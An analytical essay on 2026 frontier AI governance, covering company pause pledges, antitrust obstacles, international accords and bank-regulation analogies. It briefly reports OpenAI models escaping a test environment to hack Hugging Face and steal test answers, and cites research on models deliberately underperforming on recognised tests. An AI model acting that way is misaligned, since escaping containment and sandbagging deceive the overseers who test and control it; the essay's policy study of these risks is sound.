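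The top-scoring companies have improved only slightly. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI rose from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01. The institute changed the number of indicators between the two editions, so small differences mean little. The index also covers much more than companies' promises, so a company can get a poor grade for not doing something it never agreed to do.

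The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Why companies withdraw promises to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what competitors did. The company removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

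*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading companies did the same and could prove it. Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would only change which company led, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could make everyone less safe.

In the earlier example of six developers, a developer that restrains itself alone ends up 14.5 worse off once losses to rivals are counted, while each gains 8 if all six restrain themselves. Anthropic withdrew a promise to restrain itself alone and offered to take part in joint restraint. But competition was already a reason not to pause alone in 2023. One thing that had changed by 2026 was that models were much closer to the abilities that might trigger a pause, so the promise was more likely to require a real sacrifice.

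Anthropic gives up nothing under the new offer until its conditions are met, and if every developer makes the same offer, each can wait for the others indefinitely. Someone would have to decide what triggers a pause and what ends it, and each company would need proof that its rivals had stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that no such arrangements existed, and that competitors might see the proposal as a rival's attempt to set the terms.

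A company that judges its own conduct can also avoid admitting that it has reached a limit it set for itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" risk level at which it has pledged to pause development until it builds better controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but that OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of the month.

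OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Developers may therefore be willing to pause alone after a serious incident, but they decide when to stop and when to restart.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026),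 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's delay of the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic did not stop its research, so it could keep improving its methods during the delay.

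Both assessments could be right. A six-week delay may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The forecast also leaves out what Anthropic wanted the time for. If the company uses the time to keep a model from being stolen, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

A second measure may do more to slow progress. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The table shows the AI Futures Project's estimates of how far such waiting periods would delay two milestones. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers keep the rule throughout a period of rapid progress.

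| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei hopes other companies will copy such measures. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which developers compete for staff and customers by being responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

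Amodei's account rests on his own experience, and he has an interest in believing it. The spread of safety frameworks gives it some support, since Anthropic published the first and competitors followed within months. But a company can copy a framework with little sacrifice, whereas copying a six-week delay would set it back six weeks. No other developer announced such a delay in the days after Amodei's essay.

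Lifland doubts that American companies could do enough even if they all slowed down together. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei says stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants American law to control its pace.

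### What the newer agreements require

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a permanent nonprofit industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to test models and implement safety frameworks, funds outside research, and lets members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It works rather like the technical side of the Basel Committee, but it has no supervisors to turn its advice into law.

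Many employees of these companies want something stronger. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they signed as individuals, so the statement did not bind their employers.

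The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump for their companies at the White House on 29 September. They agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists these as internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

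Outside auditors are an advance on the 2023 commitments, which had no one to check them. But the auditors report faults to the company's own board, which may not act on them. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board could give auditors somewhere else to report.

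The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are less demanding. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September, and people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped develop them. The principles call for human accountability, a fair sharing of benefits and "prudence at the frontier". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there are ten principles and no list of signatories, so nobody could say which company had broken one.

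| Arrangement | Deadline | Limit on models | Outside checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | Outside testing of models, but no monitoring of the promises | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | None | None | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | February 2025 | Each company sets its own | Up to each company | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None | None | Asks for tools that would make them possible | None |
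| White House accord, September 2026 | None | None | Independent auditor or evaluator | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None | None | None | None |

Some of these companies also made promises in the Paris declaration, which they signed with governments. None of the arrangements in the table sets a common limit that would stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

The US government, by contrast, did hold models back in the summer of 2026, although its testing order is voluntary. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. The government had published few rules, so companies could not easily tell what would satisfy it, but it had a legal power over them that no group of competitors has over its members.

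### When a joint pause counts as collusion

Competitors who agree to sell less can usually charge more, which is why American law is strict about such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as "illegal per se", which means that the companies cannot defend them by giving a good reason.

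Felstead, a researcher on antitrust and AI, thinks a court might put a joint pause in that category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The risk depends on the pause's design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until the first has found and fixed the problem. Felstead compares three versions.

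| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The developers sign an agreement to pause | High, because a court might see a plain restriction of output |

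The legally safest agreement is also the least likely to work. Developers need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating before they can trust one another to pause. Each of these would help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are for Congress to make. Felstead accepts that courts might treat AI more generously, since most of the people at risk have no dealings with the companies. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state lawsuits that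 federal officials could not prevent.

Felstead sees two legal routes around the antitrust problem. In the first, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have already opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for joint safety work. Guidance would be fairly quick, but it would not bind the courts or the states.

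Congress could also pass a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Such a law would also solve the problem of pausing alone, at least among American developers. Felstead thinks it is the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

He opposes a general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. The few leading developers would profit from agreeing to release models more slowly, whether or not the models were dangerous. A court or regulator could more easily tell a safety agreement from collusion if the agreement named the dangerous ability in advance and ended once an independent tester found that the developers had dealt with it.

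### Rivals outside the club

Smaller developers have reason to fear standards that their largest competitors write. Suppose outside audits cost $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $50 million. If governments or large customers demanded such audits, the smaller company might have to leave the market. Basel II gave large banks a similar advantage over small ones.

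The White House scores show that existing commitments suit the largest companies well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership might have helped, since the Forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments. More likely, its members had more staff for safety work and the commitments were more relevant to them. Wang and colleagues point out that strict security for model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models, and they recommend giving different duties to different kinds of company.

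Defenders of these clubs can reply that most small companies would not have to follow the rules. The first White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company could build weaker ones without following them. The Forum also publishes its technical reports, which saves others the expense of working out the methods. A company with a modest budget can also build a dangerous model. DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed the Future of Life Institute's index overall, and exempting them because of their size would leave a gap in the rules.

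The objection applies much less to a voluntary pause than to an expensive standard, because a pause by the leading developers gives those behind them time to catch up. But if the leaders persuaded a government to make everyone stop at once, their rivals would have to stay behind. A law with a fixed capability threshold, like the one Felstead describes, would let smaller developers keep working until they reached the threshold.

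## What groups of governments and the United Nations have agreed on frontier AI

Smaller groups of governments have not written firmer rules on frontier AI than larger ones. The European Union's AI Act, which covers 27 countries, is backed by fines. Groups of two, seven and nine governments have so far produced only voluntary promises and arrangements for sharing information.

### Two governments, then seven

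In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They planned another round of talks for November, but it is unclear whether those talks took place.

An incident channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and started attacking Chinese computers, a quick message from Washington might keep Beijing from mistaking this for a military attack. Such a channel is easier for rivals to accept than a safety rule because neither government would have to admit inspectors or restrain its companies, but it also does less to prevent the escape.

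The G7 began its work on advanced AI, the Hiroshima process, under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October its leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct that lists 11 actions for developers, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer the same questions about how they follow the code. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, filed the first reports that spring.

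The OECD publishes companies' answers without grading them, so a reader can learn that two companies test their models differently but not whether either tests enough. Japan has also gathered a "Friends Group" of about 50 countries that support the process from outside the G7. The group has widened the audience for the process but has not made the code more demanding.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. About 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the discussions by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

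Counts of signatories differ because the text stayed open to new ones. The official list that Government.nl published the next day has nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list that the Prime Minister of Canada published omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four research and civil society groups.

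The official copies also differ by one word, "verification". The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the areas where the signers want immediate results, but the Canadian copy leaves it out.

The signers made promises on seven main subjects:

| Subject | Promise | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks | No deadline |
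| Outside testing | Developers will support tests by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Safety standards | All signers will ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on what each country requires |
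| Incidents | Signers see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents | They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels for raising concerns | Concerns must rest on reasonable grounds |
| Large-scale damage | Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible, including across borders | No promise to pass such laws |

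The promise on outside testing is the most heavily qualified. It first limits testing to cases "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", then says developers will support it "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could refuse an evaluator by calling the test inappropriate, disproportionate or inconsistent with its arrangements, and the text gives nobody the authority to overrule the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the US government, so they could keep this promise without changing anything.

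The promise of strict compliance, though much more firmly worded, requires little of OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, their home country. The executive order of June 2026 leaves testing voluntary there, so they have few safety standards to comply with. The promise requires more in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the EU's AI Act applies.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. It cannot cover copies that others have downloaded, which matters for companies such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs that publish the weights of some of their models. The signers acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", which means altering a published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They promise no specific remedy and say any response should preserve the benefits of open models.

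The signers also agreed to develop common methods for evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. This would help governments compare models, but the text does not set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Two of the three leading American developers did, but the US government has the most power to hold them to their commitments. Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, incident alerts and responsibility, but the list of signatories is much shorter than the list of participants.

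Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. CeSIA's earlier *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argued against relying on voluntary principles, because CeSIA expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore them. CeSIA wants a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The new body would help set common "red lines" for AI and check that developers respect them. CeSIA accepts that data centres differ from nuclear facilities, but thinks inspectors could use some of the same methods in both.

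The record of company pledges partly supports CeSIA's pessimism. Companies have been better at keeping promises to test and publish than promises to pause. The Paris promises mostly concern testing and disclosure, so companies may keep many of them, but the text could still do little to stop a dangerous release.

### The network of testing institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are government bodies that test models or study how to test them.

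The network runs joint tests through its institutes but does not tell developers what to do. One purpose of the tests is to learn why two laboratories can get different results from the same model. In a 2025 exercise, the institutes tested models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Such testing might reveal the weaknesses in African and Caribbean languages that delegates raised in Barbados.

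A binding rule would need common evaluation methods, because a limit on dangerous abilities means little if every country measures them differently. The Paris signers gave the network a role in this when they recognised that it could make evaluation methods more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They did not give it the power to demand access to a model, so an institute still needs a national law or the developer's consent to get access.

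### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, a larger group of governments had used stronger language. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, as of 21 September. The countries include Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The call also stayed open to more countries, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 by the next day. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them.

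The signers cited recent cases in which AI systems evaded testing safeguards and broke into real systems. They made separate requests of companies, governments and the UN.

The signers asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Unlike the Paris Call, the text has no qualifier such as "where appropriate". But the signers did not promise to pass laws requiring the tests, so it is unclear who would make them mandatory.

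Governments and regional organisations were to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The signers also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which addresses a common complaint about small clubs.

They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Bringing states together would need the most preparation, because they would have to agree in advance on which abilities matter and how to measure them, and someone would have to tell the institution that a model had reached a threshold. A developer might know that months before releasing the model. The leading developers are based in countries that did not sign, and EU law mainly covers the models they put on the European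 market.

A small group produced the Call, but it wants an inclusive forum to do the main work. The Call doesn't commit its signers to accept the institution's decisions, or even to vote to create it.

### Britain's plan for the G20

The United Kingdom did not sign the Call in September. But that week Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek agreement on common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Unlike the groups behind the Call and the Paris text, it includes both the United States and China.

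Burnham gave a committee of senior members of Parliament more detail about the proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives its central principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

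The immediate concern was AI that helps to build better AI. Burnham read the committee an excerpt from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It said that it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually improve itself without human involvement.

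Britain intends to seek the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Because the G20 works by consensus, a government that disliked the agreement could then delay both it and the British law. A British law on its own could reach part of a leading developer's work without other governments' consent, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

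Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Governments might still agree on a principle as broad as human control, because they could do so while disagreeing about what it requires. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because someone has to choose who carries them out and give them access.

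### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It covers foreign companies too, so American and Chinese developers must meet these requirements to offer such models in the EU.

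The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, and restrict their sale or order their withdrawal. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. For example, signers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it obeys the law, and developers that refuse must show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,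 and Meta refused to sign.

CeSIA finds this law weak as well. Its *Attachez vos ceintures* points out that companies cannot sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification, whereas AI developers evaluate their own models against acceptable risk levels they chose themselves. The code partly addresses this criticism because it calls for signers to bring in independent evaluators, but it allows exceptions, for instance when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Developers still set their own risk levels, much as they did under the Seoul commitments, but the Commission can now challenge their choices.

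The Act may also not cover models that a developer keeps for its own research, because its duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market. The Paris Call does not have this gap. The British institute's warning was about this kind of internal use.

### The United Nations

On 23 September 2026 the heads of three large AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. They warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) calls the briefing unprecedented, although the Council had debated AI several times since 2023.

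The Security Council falls between a club and an inclusive forum because it has only 15 members but can impose obligations on all 193 UN members. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle do the same for AI models that help people build such weapons. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a resolution. The September meeting did not test whether they would allow binding AI rules, because it was a briefing, which creates no obligations.

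The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, has much less power. Its main product was a co-chairs' summary, which records what participants said but does not commit them to anything. The General Assembly also limited the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, which excludes one of the main reasons governments fear each other's models.

In November, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, but the UN has rarely produced a treaty that quickly. In December 2019, the General Assembly decided to negotiate a convention on cybercrime. It adopted the convention five years later, and states then still had to ratify it. A year might be enough for a political declaration with common terms and testing methods, but it would be no more binding than the Paris Call.

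### Whether smaller groups wrote firmer texts

The table scores the agreements on the three properties that Abbott and colleagues used, with a middle grade for texts that are detailed in some places and vague in others. It leaves out the G20 compact and the framework Guterres wants, because governments have not agreed on either.

| Arrangement | Members | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
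| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 2 | Low | Unclear | Low |
| G7 Hiroshima code and reporting scheme | 7 | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Paris Call | 9 governments and 9 companies | Low | Low | Low |
| Network of testing institutes | 10 at its launch | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | Low | Low | Low |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 27 | High | Moderate | High |
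| UN Global Dialogue | 193 | Low | Low | Low |

Small groups reached agreements faster, but they did not agree on anything strict. Macron's meeting produced a text in a day, though officials had presumably drafted it beforehand. The AI Act took more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the start of its enforcement powers.

The Paris Call and the Call for Control are the closest comparison because they appeared within two months of each other and five governments signed both: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Paris Call came from the smaller group but has the weaker sentence on testing. The most obvious reason is that developers signed it and had to accept its wording. The governments behind the Call for Control could demand mandatory tests in September because others would have to carry them out. Some of these governments have power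 over OpenAI through the AI Act, but the Call for Control doesn't commit them to use it. Its language is firmer, but it may change less than a qualified promise by OpenAI.

The AI Act is weak evidence that large groups write firmer rules, because the EU's 27 members had given it a parliament, courts and the power to make laws before anyone proposed regulating AI. A new body of the same size would have none of these.

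The EU's voting rules also mattered. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising developers to protect, just as some Basel Committee members had large banks to protect. Any one of the three could have blocked the law under a consensus rule, but blocking an EU law normally takes at least four governments that represent more than 35% of the population. The three represented about 47% but still needed a fourth government. They were able to bargain, and the final law relies heavily on a code of practice, but it kept the binding duties.

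US participation is a better guide than a group's size to which texts stayed voluntary. The United States belongs to the dialogue with China, the G7, the testing network and the UN, and none of these has placed a binding duty on frontier developers. However, the Paris Call and the Call for Control are also voluntary, and the United States signed neither, so its absence does not by itself lead to binding rules.

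Google's decision to sign the EU's code of practice but not the Paris Call shows that the EU has legal power over companies that the Paris group lacks. The AI Act applies to Google's models in Europe whether or not the company signs the code, whereas Google faced no consequences for staying out of the Paris Call.

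## How far the banking evidence carries over to frontier AI

The banking record is a good guide to how governments bargain over strict rules and how companies get around them, but not to how much time governments have or what happens when a few countries stay out. The Basel Committee took 14 years to agree on a capital ratio, and most countries that ignored the ratio did little harm to anyone else. In AI, models that anyone can download match the best closed ones within months, and a downloadable model without safeguards can help criminals anywhere.

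### Proposals to copy bank regulation

In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then governor of the Bank of Spain and chair of the Basel Committee, told the Financial Times that the world was less likely to find the right answer to AI without a coordinated response (Prakash 2024, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). He found it remarkable that financial regulators still coordinated so closely when other fields did not, and thought governments could draw on that experience for AI. He recommended cooperation but did not propose copying any particular rule.

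In *Managing AI in banking*, an April speech about banks' own use of AI, Hernández de Cos (2024) argued that the problems this raised were "not insurmountable" if central banks and supervisors adapted and worked together. Banks' use of AI is an easier problem than frontier safety, because a supervisor can already order a bank to stop using a model it doesn't trust.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows much more from banking regulation. "Macro-prudential" rules guard against risks that build up across many banks at once. Mehta wants similar protection against AI models that developers use inside their own laboratories, which existing law barely covers. A body in each country would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches and pass them to specialists who could respond. Countries would share a reporting format but enforce their own rules, as they do with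 Basel standards.

Three measurements would do the work of a bank's capital ratio. The first copies risk-weighted assets:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the number of calculations used to train the model. A is how far the model can act by itself, and R is how many systems and users it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous model for A and its most widely used model for R. A model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, with A at 0.8 and R at 0.5, would score 10²⁶ × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 × 10²⁵.

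The second measurement counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and the third scores how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. A developer whose model did badly would have to isolate it more strictly, release it more slowly or pay for more independent audits. These requirements would tighten whenever abilities across the industry rose quickly, as regulators can require more capital under Basel III during a credit boom. Mehta also adapts Basel III's disclosure rules, its stricter treatment of the most important banks, and the plans banks write for their own closure.

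### Supervisors with powers of their own

The Basel Committee could manage without legal authority because its members could already license, restrict and close banks. Its agreements only had to change how members used these powers.

Most governments would have to create an equivalent supervisor for AI. Mehta gives the American role to the export-control agency and the federal testing center, but acknowledges that neither can compel developers to report incidents. The plan would therefore start as a voluntary pilot.

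Andrew Bailey, the chair of the FSB, raised the same problem in a letter to the G20 in August 2026. "The risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders," he wrote, as quoted in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026). He also said many countries had no systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported for Reuters. Bailey asked authorities to support safe and responsible releases, according to the FSB. But he was writing to finance ministers and central bank governors, who can make a bank prepare for an AI-assisted attack and usually have no power to make a developer hold back a model.

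The European Union is the main exception, since the European Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model. The United States also used export controls to delay releases in the summer of 2026, so a government may find that an old law gives it enough power in an emergency.

Bank supervisors also have help that AI regulators would lack. Investors charge a weak bank more to borrow, which warns supervisors of trouble, and a central bank can lend to banks during a panic. Mehta points out that nobody continuously reprices an AI laboratory's risk and that no institution could reverse the spread of a dangerous system. The first AI rules would therefore have to prevent disasters more reliably than the first bank rules did.

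### Measuring danger

Supervisors can calculate a bank's capital from its accounts, even if they disagree with the bank about what its loans are worth, but an AI developer has no equivalent records that show how dangerous its model is.

Testers instead try to get the model to do something dangerous. If they fail, the model may be incapable of it, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

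People disagree even about which of two models is more capable. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But K3 was 95 days behind them on an independent index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

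The testers' access to a model also affects what they find. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to a model's internals counts as a full hour, while an hour with its ordinary public interface counts as 0.2 hours. If a government institute tested a model for 500 hours through the public interface, its work would count as 100 hours. The developer's own team, with full access, would reach the same total in 200 hours, even if the formula halved its hours because it was not independent.

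Developers could manipulate these measurements much as banks manipulated risk weights. In the earlier example, a developer that put its model's reach at 0.1 instead of 0.5 would cut its score by 80% without making the model safer. Mehta's remedy is modelled on the output floor in Basel III. Assessors would use standard tables to set A and R, and developers would publish the standard score beside their own. The Basel Committee agreed on its floor 13 years after it published Basel II, but an AI regulator could include one from the start.

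### Foreign markets and rival states

Many governments adopted Basel standards partly so that foreign regulators would let their banks expand. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell to British customers over the internet without opening an office in Britain.

Britain could still bar its banks and hospitals from buying models from developers that skipped safety tests. This would hurt a company that relies on subscription revenue. It would put less pressure on a developer that gives its model away, and would not stop a criminal from downloading a copy.

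Rivalry between governments is also more serious in AI. Japan had commercial reasons to resist the 1988 accord, but it was an American ally, and neither government expected capital ratios to determine the outcome of a war. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI could alter the balance of power among nations. Governments that believe this will judge a safety rule partly by its effect on which country leads in AI.

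China's seat on the Basel Committee shows that rivals can share technical rules. Assessors gave China's bank rules the top grade, but they mainly read published regulations, whereas inspectors of an AI laboratory might need to see work with military value.

### The harm one outsider can do

Ethiopia's decision to keep the 1988 bank rules mostly affected Ethiopia. A large bank's failure can spread abroad, but a bank failure in a small country with few foreign banking links does little damage elsewhere. The Basel Committee could therefore do most of its job without persuading every country to adopt its rules.

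Misuse of AI is different because a criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave hacking and sensitive biology tasks to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that a later version produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled experiment by the research group Epoch AI.

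Attacks on browsers are familiar, and software companies can fix the flaws they exploit. But a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule against publishing dangerous models has to work before publication.
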